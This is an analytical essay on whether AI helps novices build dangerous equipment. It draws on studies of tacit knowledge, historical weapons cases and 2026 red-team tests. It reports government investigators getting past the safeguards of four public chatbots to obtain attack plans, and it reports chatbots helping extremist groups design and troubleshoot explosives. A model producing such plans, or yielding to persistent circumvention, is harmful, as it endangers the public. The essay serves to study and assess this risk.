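A biology laboratory is an imperfect stand-in for a workshop, but the two share some difficulties because both require manual skill. A beginner can read how to solder a joint or seal a vacuum chamber and still do it badly, as people in the trial could with keeping cells alive. If video taught laboratory technique better than chatbots did, it will probably also teach welding better.

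Fault-finding also looks similar, because the novice has to notice what matters, describe it, and choose between several plausible explanations. Chatbots that misread photographs of circuit boards and invented buttons on laboratory machines had the same weakness, a poor grasp of the particular object in front of the user. This weakness may improve quickly, but better general advice won't fix it.

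None of the experiments tested whether AI makes it easier to source parts and materials. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, and Anthropic supplied a robot. Sourcing may take a hobbyist a few weeks of phone calls, but it may be the hardest stage for someone who wants controlled materials.

Simulation is also a reason to expect AI to help more with equipment than it did with cells. Software can check a circuit or a bracket before anyone makes it, so an AI system can find and correct many of its own design errors, although simulation can't detect a bad solder joint. No comparable program can predict whether a dish of cells will survive a beginner's handling. Teachers interviewed for *PCEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models handle small electronics projects, considered checking by simulation a major strength. They also complained that the models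 didn't give students instructions one connection at a time, which seems easy to fix.

Feedback is also faster, since a builder can often see within seconds whether a change to a circuit has worked, while cells may take days. The builder can make more attempts in the same time, and in the first section's example, extra attempts raised the chance of finishing more than AI did. Bad advice also wastes less time, because the user can reject a wrong suggestion in a minute and ask for another. This advantage disappears when a mistake destroys an expensive part or electrocutes the builder.

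Another difference is that beginners building hardware can order custom circuit boards and metal parts, which spares them much of the delicate handwork. Biology has similar services. Active Site gave its participants ready-made pieces of DNA, and a commercial laboratory sequenced what they assembled. But participants could not buy a dish of healthy cells and submit it.

The biology trial probably understates how much AI can help a beginner with ordinary electronics, including some high-voltage apparatus that can kill its builder. It is probably a better guide to precision equipment, where progress depends on slow, careful work and on measurements that a novice may not know how to make. It is least informative about weapons that need controlled materials and secrecy. These are judgments about which bottleneck matters most for each kind of equipment, and a trial could prove them wrong.

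Such a trial would be practical. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its organizers, writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The organizer recommends running such trials about twice a year, with faster benchmarks in between.

A hardware version could ask novices to build a harmless low-voltage device, giving them a budget instead of parts so that the test includes sourcing. Following the advice from Los Alamos, the organizers could let people who fail at one stage continue from a finished example, which would show where AI helps. The device should be easy enough for a reasonable number of people to finish. If 20% could build it without AI, about 85 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate.

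## What earlier technologies show about written instructions and practical skill

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence on whole hardware projects comes from people who tried to build complicated devices from written instructions before chatbots existed. Several sociologists have concluded from these attempts that people rarely get equipment working from documents alone, because they also need tacit knowledge from someone who has already succeeded. If that is generally true, an AI system that only makes documents easier to find and follow won't greatly increase the number of people who can build dangerous equipment. The sociologists' conclusion holds up well for some devices and badly for others.

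### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *The TEA Set* (1974), followed a new kind of gas laser as it spread to British laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. It was called the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric", because it worked with gas at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, the smooth electrical discharge that powers a gas laser tends to collapse into a spark, and many scientists had thought this problem could not be solved.

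The laser wasn't especially elaborate, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Any laser laboratory already owned most of it, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Collins could also tell clearly whether an attempt had succeeded, because the laser either worked or didn't.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Scientists had published a good deal about the laser by the time he wrote, but he met nobody who had built one from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the 12 transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period.

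One British laboratory bought a finished laser after its own attempt failed. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, couldn't explain why, and gave up.

Competition explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who received visitors often answered every question but volunteered nothing, so the visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about.

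But the hosts often didn't know what mattered either. One builder had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that it had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. A second filed the electrodes roughly to shape by hand, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the first British laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it didn't talk to the second.

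In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what a visit could teach. The laser's circuit diagram showed which parts to connect, but not that one connection had to be short. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put a heavy component on the bench, too far from the rest of the laser, unless they had seen a working laser and knew to build a frame to hold the component close.

People who had only heard about the laser couldn't teach others to build it. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

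Collins acknowledges several limits of the study. The laser was new, so few scientists had learned the relevant skills in their training, and he expected it to illustrate his argument unusually well. He did not rule out that someone could build one from publications. He found the laboratories by asking each for the names of others, which could have missed people working alone, although a questionnaire to every physics department in the country found no one else.

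Many of the documents were also bad. Some scientists told Collins that the early articles would have misled a builder. A later, unusually detailed article was a better test of written instructions because it gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins wrote before anyone knew whether the laboratory's laser worked.

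### Whether nuclear weapons could be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that designers learn much of their craft from other designers. If design work stopped and the last generation retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft, even if it had the old documents.

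Their evidence is the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. In a summary for The Independent, they write that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, expected the hard part to be producing the nuclear material. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

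This shows that engineering was a large part of the job, but it is weak evidence about copying an existing design, because the first builders had no documents to follow and had to discover the explicit knowledge too. The Soviet Union is a better test. Its spies obtained a detailed description of an American bomb, yet it did not test its own until August 1949. But Soviet engineers also had to build an entire industry to produce the nuclear material, so the delay doesn't show how much time they lost because they lacked tacit knowledge.

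Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, asks how essential tacit knowledge is. His partial list of what a state needs includes nuclear material, processing plants, money, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. A state that lacks any of these can't build a bomb, however skilled its designers are. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

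The designers' recollections also need some caution. In *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, Spinardi (1998) says that people can always dispute how much tacit knowledge matters, and that their disagreements tend to follow their social interests. A weapons laboratory that wants to keep its budget, for example, has reason to stress how quickly skills disappear.

The thesis is most convincing for institutions that already have a working weapon and might lose the ability to make another. It is less convincing for a newcomer, who would have better computers than the original designers and would know from the start that the device can work.

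### A bomb design from open sources

In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the US government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test whether newcomers could design a nuclear bomb. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory picked three physicists with new doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They were to use only unclassified information to design a weapon that would give a small nation real influence abroad.

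By the end of 1965 the physicists had a rough design. The whole project took about three person-years of work, according to *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation* (2003), published by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. It quotes the physicists' judgement that the design was "credible without a test". They didn't think the same was possible for a hydrogen bomb.

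According to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025), the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Wellerstein (2012) goes further in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment*, saying that by then essentially no secrets remained in nuclear weapon design.

Two of the physicists told journalists they had learned that their device would have matched the force of the Hiroshima bomb. But the government has released the project's report only with heavy redactions, and the Nuclear Museum notes that these make it unclear how successful the design was.

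Even if the design was excellent, the experiment covered only the first two stages of a hardware project. Nobody obtained material, made parts, assembled anything or had to diagnose a failure. The physicists also had years of training in physics, salaries, a technical library and computer support. The result therefore doesn't contradict most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about engineering. It mainly undermines the idea that a newcomer needs an experienced bomb designer to produce a plausible plan.

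This also limits what AI can add. If three new PhDs could produce a credible design in the 1960s, a state that can hire physicists does not need AI to produce one. AI could make a larger difference to a group with no physicists, because agents can now do many of the calculations, but that group would still have to complete every stage after the design.

### A cult with a rifle factory

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, also tried to manufacture rifles, and it had far more than instructions to work with. Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons*, which draws on American studies from the period, reports that the cult had more than $1 billion in assets and over 300 scientists and engineers. A popular account, Crime Library's *False Prophet*, reports that it bought a failing ironworks, stripped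 it of machine tools worth millions of dollars, and equipped a 47,000-square-foot factory.

The cult set out to make 1,000 copies of a Russian automatic rifle, according to *Other Violent Incidents*, published by Japan's Ministry of Justice. Its members produced many parts from late June 1994 and were making rifles until 1 January 1995. The ministry gives no total, but accounts of the trials usually say the cult finished one rifle.

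The cult got very little for its investment. Rifles are an old technology, and factories have made them by the million. The cult produced many parts but few rifles, as one would expect if the bottleneck was making the parts fit together.

Other explanations are possible, though. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, published by NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, describes a group that readily bought equipment but paid too little attention to technical difficulties. Competent managers with the same staff might have done better. The cult also ran out of time. It had only six months to set up mass production before a national newspaper reported, on 1 January 1995, that investigators had found traces of nerve gas near its compound. The cult then began hiding its weapons work.

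One working rifle also shows that the cult could build the weapon. It failed at mass production, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to arm a thousand people but much less to someone who wants a single weapon.

The cult's other programmes suggest that the need for practical skill varies between technologies. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a team led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig interviewed former leaders of the cult. At the launch, Danzig said that biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training could follow a chemical recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The condition about training matters because a written procedure can look sufficient when the person reading it learned the practical part years earlier.

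### 3D-printed firearms

With printed firearms, by contrast, a digital file replaces some of the skill needed to make a gun. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, and a basic one costs a few hundred dollars. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published files for a plastic pistol that fired one shot. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the US State Department demanded that the group take them down. Police in the Australian state of New South Wales printed two copies, and one burst when they fired it.

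Little seemed to follow for several years. In October 2014 a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for making guns with a printer, and in 2019 British police reported what they believed was their country's first such conviction. Meanwhile, hobbyists kept testing and revising designs in public, and printers became cheaper and more reliable. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, reporters found resistance fighters carrying printed guns.

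Everytown for Gun Safety, a US gun control group, asked police in 20 US cities how many 3D-printed guns they had recovered. The total rose from just over 30 in 2020 to 325 in 2024. Officers getting better at recognizing printed guns may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. The 20 cities can't represent the country as a whole.

American police recovered and submitted for tracing 1,629 suspected privately made firearms in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Many came from kits of nearly finished parts, so the count mainly reflects how easy assembly had become. It also shows that many people will make a gun at home once the difficult work has been done for them.

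Printed firearms are an exception to the rule about documents partly because a printer carries out the design file itself. The designer's decisions about shape and size reach the finished part without depending on the builder's judgement, whereas a reader of Collins's articles had to interpret them and then do the work by hand. Factories make circuit boards and metal parts from uploaded files in the same way.

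Even with the file, the builder still needs some skill to print the parts well, finish them and put them together. A gunman who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 killed two people, but his home-made weapons, some of which had printed parts, jammed repeatedly.

### What separates the cases

| Device | Does it tolerate small errors? | How soon do builders learn of a mistake? | Can they buy or print the parts? | Who helps? |
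|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | Not in certain places, which few people could identify | At once, but usually without learning the cause | Mostly | Rivals, reluctantly |
| Nuclear weapon | Unclear from the public record | Nth Country physicists had only calculations | Not the nuclear material | Almost nobody outside a state programme |
| Aum's rifles | Probably little where parts must fit | Quickly | The cult made its own | Nobody outside the cult |
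| Printed firearms | More than a factory rifle, with a risk of injury | Quickly | Many of them | A large online community |

Tolerance for error matters because a written description is always incomplete, and a builder can fill the gaps if most reasonable guesses work. The laser's builders had trouble because they couldn't tell which details had to be precise. The electrodes tolerated far more error than the instructions implied, and the length of one connection tolerated much less than the diagram implied.

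Feedback helps only if it points to a cause. A laser that doesn't work gives immediate feedback, but one group whose copy seemed perfect learned nothing useful from its failure. Hobbyists who print a part can see where it cracks, change the file and print another the same evening. They can also post a photograph and ask whether anyone has seen the same crack.

People who buy standard parts leave the demanding work to a factory. Many printed guns combine a printed frame with metal parts made by a company, which are easy to get in the United States and much harder to get in countries that restrict them. Aum's members didn't have this advantage because they tried to make the precise parts themselves.

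Of the four factors, a helpful community may matter most. The laser builders had suitable equipment and quick feedback, but generally failed until somebody helped them. Many amateurs have built fusors with a forum's help, although high voltage and vacuum leave little room for error. The cases are too few and too different to separate the factors properly. People are also more likely to form a community around a device that amateurs can build, so the community may be partly a result of amateurs' success as well as a cause of it.

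Online communities also change what a newcomer needs to learn in person. When experienced builders explain why someone's part failed, they make some of their tacit knowledge explicit. This takes time. Printed firearms took about seven years to go from a pistol that might burst to designs that police were finding in many cities.

### Can AI convey tacit knowledge?

The argument that AI differs from a document starts with the fact that much of the knowledge Collins's laboratories lacked had never been written down. The three-word sentence "Banister rail works" would have saved one laboratory about six months.

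A chatbot can supply such sentences if they were in its training data. It has no rival laboratory and no publication to protect, so it lacks the motives that kept Collins's scientists quiet. A good chatbot also volunteers information that the user didn't know to request. The builder with the heavy component on the bench could send a photograph, and a model that understands the physics might notice that the connection is too long.

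An assistant should add most to a manual by helping with fault-finding. A manual's writer has to guess in advance what will go wrong, whereas a chatbot can respond to the fault a builder actually has. In the student circuit repairs, the chatbots usually suggested the true cause but were unreliable with photographs, so the evidence for this is encouraging but uneven.

The failure of Collins's go-betweens is a serious reason to doubt how much a chatbot can help, because it too has all the particulars but has never built anything. The comparison isn't exact, because a go-between in 1971 could mostly repeat what one laboratory had told him, while a chatbot can calculate and draw on accounts from thousands of builders. The comparison is closest for a new or secret device, where few builders have written anything and even they may not know why their version works. A chatbot can't pass on a detail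 that earlier builders never noticed, though it might work it out from physics or from the user's own test results.

Collins later argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge resides in society rather than in individuals, according to Taber's (2013) review of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. People absorb this knowledge by living and working with others, and Collins used it to explain why humans can act according to social context and machines can't. His argument is weaker now than when the book was published in 2010, because language models have learned to handle a great deal of social context from text alone. It may still hold for a craft whose practitioners communicate mainly by showing each other things.

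The need for practice is harder to overcome. A chatbot can explm how a good weld looks and criticize a photograph of a bad one, but a builder gets better at welding only through repetition. This takes time and uses up material, and with some equipment a mistake can be fatal. In Active Site's biology trial, novices with 2025 models were no more likely to master the core laboratory skills than novices with only the internet, although bad advice was partly to blame.

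Materials are a separate problem, since a builder who has advice about a controlled material still has to obtain it. Aum could buy machine tools because it was rich and the tools were legal. A chatbot can help a builder find an ordinary supplier, but no ordinary supplier could have sold the Nth Country physicists the fissile material their design required.

Printed firearms suggest that AI may let more people build devices without teaching them much practical skill. Gun designers put their knowledge into files, and printers did work that would once have required a machinist. An AI system that writes reliable files for printers, circuit-board factories and machine shops would do the same for other devices. Builders would then need much less manual skill for devices made mostly from such parts, so it would matter less whether a chatbot can teach that skill. They would still need almost as much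 skill as before for precision equipment that someone has to align, test and adjust over months.

A private AI assistant could give someone building a weapon in secret some of the help that hobbyists get from each other. But its advice is likely to be best on subjects that people discuss openly, and those who know how to build the most closely guarded weapons have published the least about the practical work.

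## Tests of public chatbots and evidence from violent plots

Someone planning an attack can privately ask a chatbot for help they couldn't seek on a hobbyists' forum. Auditors and researchers have posed as attackers to find out what public chatbots would tell them. Others have looked for signs of AI use in arrests, court files and the accounts of former militants. The tests show what an attacker could get from a chatbot, and the cases show that some attackers have tried. It is much harder to tell whether AI helped any of them build a weapon they couldn't have built otherwise.

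### The GAO tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, then the four most widely used AI platforms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes two scenarios that the investigators chose after talking to experts: a homemade bomb intended to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

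All four produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Each plan named specific targets in a major US city, and three also suggested when to attack. The investigators' prompts triggered every platform's safeguards, but the investigators got around them each time.

GAO adds that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Saving that much time could matter, because a plotter who has to work for months may lose interest, change their mind or attract police attention. But if the information was already available, a patient plotter could have produced a similar plan without AI. GAO's summary describes no comparison group working with a search engine, so the tests don't measure uplift.

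The investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four tests succeeded, but that would happen about one time in 16 even if each had only a 50% chance of success. The tests therefore show that the platforms could produce such plans, but only roughly how reliably. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

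One company's figures suggest how the safeguards could work most of the time and still fail. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, discussed more than 300 of the agency's prompts with the company. Its representatives said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the investigators wanted. Walsh replied that his team still got the information it was after.

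Suppose a platform responds safely to 99% of dangerous prompts. If the responses were independent, someone who sent 300 such prompts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Real responses aren't independent, one answer is rarely a whole plan, and a company can close the account long before the 300th attempt. Still, a persistent user is much more likely to get a harmful answer than someone who sends a single prompt.

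### How GAO checked the plans

The investigators verified the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised them on which parts they could safely check. According to ABC News, one expert was a bomb squad commander at a large city's fire department. Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect.

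The experts confirmed that the designs were sound on paper, but GAO doesn't list building a device among these checks. Its conclusion is also hypothetical, since it describes the harm that would have followed "had we been malicious actors and carried out the plans".

A bomb technician's opinion of a plan is much stronger evidence than a file that opens correctly in design software. But that opinion covers only the early stages of a project, and the plan helps less if a later stage would have stopped the plotter anyway. A sound plan may be a large part of the work of building a crude weapon, but it is a small part of building a nuclear one.

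The checks also found errors. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that, in another case, high walls would have made the targets difficult to see. GAO still judged all four plans sufficient, which seems reasonable because anyone could discover these mistakes by visiting the site. An error in a device's design is more serious, because a novice may not notice it until the device fails or explodes early.

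All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings and disputed the comparison between models.

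Anthropic has a point about the comparison, because one run per platform on two different scenarios can't show which platform is safest. GAO also withheld the names of the platforms behind each result. The companies may be right that their safeguards have improved, but newer models can also provide more information. Only another test would show whether a plotter now gets less help.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said that the threat from AI "is no longer theoretical". Investigators got dangerous information from all four services, which justifies concern about them, but the tests don't show that more people can now build a working bomb.

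### Testing more models

Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, tested many more models. Its researchers sent over 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use to 27 models, and 32% of the requests, or more than 700, produced "genuinely usable" information, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Other accounts of the organization's work give different figures. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed its safety test, while the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, writes that a third of the 27 models gave helpful responses. The ICCT may have mistaken the share of requests for the share of models. A model can fail a safety test by answering only some of the dangerous requests, so a much higher share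 of models could fail even if only 32% of answers were usable.

This test gives a better idea of how often models provide dangerous help than GAO's test does. But graders judged whether the answers were usable, and no novice tried to use them. Active Site's biology trial showed that novices with access to AI may still fail at the practical work.

### Counting plots that involved AI

Tests can't show whether real attackers use chatbots, so ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) examines actual plots, mainly in Europe and North America, for cases in which people used generative AI to prepare violence. It focuses on operations, so it leaves out the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

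ICCT has identified "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots in the two regions since the beginning of 2025, and says it analyses twelve. These counts are compatible because eleven is a minimum, and ICCT states the 2025 starting date only for the eleven. Neither count is an estimate of how many plotters use AI.

The twelve cases are also plots, not devices or completed attacks. ICCT opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege the teenager used AI in the potential planning, but most details remain secret. Such a case counts as AI-assisted even though the public doesn't know what the chatbot contributed or whether the suspect intended to build anything.

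A list of cases from 2025 by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, includes bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, a mass stabbing at a school in Finland, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers and a foiled plot in Singapore. ABC News reports that authorities have also linked AI to the planning of mass shootings in Florida and Canada. The knife attacks and shootings provide little evidence about who can build dangerous equipment, because an attacker with a knife or a factory-made gun doesn't need to build anything.

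### What the records show about two bombings

The Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases are more informative because investigators released details about how the bombers used AI and what other resources they had.

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died at the scene, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police released questions he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had provided information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

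These records are good evidence that Livelsberger used AI while preparing the attack, but they do little to show that he needed it. He was an experienced soldier who could also have searched the web. ChatGPT may have saved him time or settled a few doubts.

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park, of Washington state, with helping him. Their complaint cites records from an AI chat application that show Bartkus researching explosives. It also alleges that Park sent him large quantities of a chemical, and that the two men experimented in Bartkus's garage when Park stayed with him earlier that year. Park died in custody before trial, so no court tested these allegations.

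If the complaint is accurate, Bartkus had help obtaining materials and practising with them, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for help with either. The student in the fusor case similarly had a chatbot but also plenty of help from other people. An accurate news report that Bartkus used AI to research a bomb might mislead readers into thinking AI was the main reason he could build one.

AI may also contribute by encouraging a builder rather than giving technical advice. A court heard in November 2026 that AI had encouraged Charles Thomson, a "doomsday prepper" who made an explosive device, according to Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026). The police raid on his apartment led to the evacuation of 80 properties. Encouragement can matter even if it doesn't improve a builder's chance of success, so a court assessing AI's contribution has to consider it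 separately from technical help.

In another case, Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned group had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025, as McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. The timing makes it plausible that AI helped, but doesn't show which part of the device, if any, depended on it.

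There is less public evidence about failures. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried to use its model to build missiles and failed. A missile needs many precise parts that work together, so it is unsurprising that access to a model was not enough. One failure doesn't show that a better-equipped group would also fail.

### What former Boko Haram members said

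The most detailed account of AI use by an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She studied Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria, and its rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026).

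The former members told Juelich they had started using AI years earlier. Both factions used it for weapons, planning, keeping their operations secret and reviewing missions afterwards. In a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, which covers African security, Juelich writes that the groups had specialized units and internal training for AI, and that it helped them plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices. The tools included ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek.

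One former fighter valued AI for its accuracy, because "trial and error can kill you", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). This suggests that AI could help by preventing fatal mistakes, which the biology trials could not measure. A bomb-maker who makes a mistake may not get another try, so advice that prevents one could be worth more to them than to someone building a circuit board. Bad advice would also be more dangerous to them.

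The interviews show that an organized group can make AI part of its routine, which a dozen scattered plots can't show. They also fit the earlier evidence that chatbots are often useful for troubleshooting. But Boko Haram already knew how to make bombs, and had bombed the United Nations headquarters in Abuja in 2011, 11 years before ChatGPT came out. The interviews are therefore mainly evidence that AI can help experienced attackers improve, not that it turns beginners into bomb-makers.

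The group could also make better use of a chatbot than most lone plotters, because it had weapons, materials and people with practical experience who could recognize a bad answer. A group like this could combine explicit knowledge from AI with its own tacit knowledge, then teach both to new members. That could eventually increase the number of competent builders, even if few of them used a chatbot themselves.

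Juelich had to rely on what former members remembered and were willing to tell her. They may have exaggerated how sophisticated their group was, or credited AI with improvements that came from practice. She interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave her a chance to notice inconsistencies but could not show whether a particular weapon worked better because of AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that she acknowledges the study's limitations and that AI may so far help only with planning attacks and troubleshooting.

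### Only detected cases appear

Researchers can count only the plots they know about, and those may differ from the rest. A commercial chatbot keeps records that can alert the company or give police evidence after an arrest. These records could make plotters who use AI easier to catch.

Suppose 50 plotters use a commercial chatbot and 50 don't. If police catch 60% of the chatbot users but 30% of the others, the known plotters will include 30 who used a chatbot and 15 who didn't. Chatbot users will make up two-thirds of the known plotters, although they were half of the total.

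The data can also be biased in the opposite direction. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, researchers at a US government-funded counter-terrorism centre have found that extremists increasingly use AI models without built-in restrictions. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no conversation on a company's servers. Police might find traces on the computer, but only after they have a reason to seize it. Datasets may therefore be least likely to include the most careful plotters.

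Failures are also easy to miss. A person who asks a chatbot about a weapon, gets stuck and gives up may never be noticed, whereas police examine the phone and computer of someone who carries out an attack. If researchers see most of the successes but few of the failures, AI will look more effective than it is. Company records could correct some of this bias, as Anthropic's disclosure about Yemen did, but companies choose which cases to publish.

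### Using AI is not the same as needing it

As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will use them too. If half of all adults used a chatbot, about half of plotters' phones would probably contain chatbot conversations, even if AI gave the plotters no useful help.

The number of AI-linked plots can therefore rise quickly without any increase in violence. Suppose police uncover 40 plots every year, and AI makes none of them more likely or more dangerous. If the share of plotters who use chatbots grows from 10% to 50%, the number of AI-linked plots will rise fivefold, from 4 to 20.

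People also built bombs from online instructions long before chatbots existed. The brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, used instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine, according to prosecutors. But instructions and even training don't guarantee success. Faisal Shahzad had learned about explosives from militants in Pakistan before he tried to bomb Times Square in 2010, but his device failed. The right comparison for an AI-assisted plotter is therefore someone with the same instructions and contacts but no chatbot, who would have had some chance of success.

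Threat assessments are a rough check on whether AI has already changed the overall threat. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, examined 41 official reports from security services in 23 European Union countries. They describe the terrorist threat as "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed" and broadly stable compared with the previous year. This is evidence against a sudden, large effect of AI in Europe, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Most of the reports also date from 2025 and predate the current models.

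A gradual effect would be harder to see in such assessments. Subrahmanian (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI will have this kind of effect, lowering barriers to planning, recruitment and propaganda without suddenly transforming terrorism.

### The number of harmless users

Most people who ask a chatbot about explosives or weapons are not planning an attack. They may be students, novelists, miners, reporters or people who have just watched a film, so it is hard to infer dangerous intent from a question.

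Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot about explosives in a year and 20 of them are planning an attack. Then only one in 5,000 is a plotter. The proportion will be higher among people whose conversations are more worrying, but many of them will probably still be curious, angry or writing fiction.

The number of violent plots involving chatbots is unknown. OpenAI has said that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). That figure covers conversations worrying enough to report, not confirmed plots. Some of the people may have had no plan, and many of the conversations may have had nothing to do with building a device.

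A list of plots can't show how likely a chatbot user is to become an attacker, because it leaves out the many harmless users. Estimating that likelihood would require comparing the list with data on everyone who asked similar questions, including those who did nothing afterwards. The risk still isn't negligible, since a small proportion of dangerous users can cause great harm.

### What would show that AI made the difference

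A convincing case would need records that rule out the other ways a plotter could have succeeded.

| Record | Explanation it could rule out |
|---|---|
| Dated evidence of earlier attempts | The plotter could already build the device |
| Search history, documents and messages | The same advice came from a website or another person |
| The complete AI conversation | The chatbot gave only vague, wrong or unused advice |
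| A forensic examination of the device | The device didn't work, or didn't depend on the advice |
| Results from similar people without AI | Most people in the plotter's position would have solved the problem anyway |

The strongest evidence that a chatbot made a difference would come from a novice who had failed repeatedly at one stage despite good instructions and plenty of time. Records would show that the chatbot then identified the problem, that the device worked because of the change it suggested, and that nobody else had given the novice the same advice. An account suspension could add evidence if the project stopped when the plotter lost access to the chatbot and resumed when they got it back.

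Even this would show only that the plotter was unlikely to have succeeded without AI in the time available. The plotter might have found the answer with another month of searching. Researchers could estimate how likely that was by giving novice volunteers a harmless device with a similar fault and comparing those who had AI with those who didn't. They would have to assume that the volunteers were as skilled and determined as the plotter.

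Better statistics could answer the broader question without settling any single case. Police forces could record, in the same way every year, whether an untrained plotter tried to build a device, how far they got, whether it worked, and what help they had. A rise in working devices among untrained people who had no human help would be much stronger evidence than a rise in the number of plotters who use chatbots. Twelve plots are far too few for this comparison, especially since some may not have involved a device.

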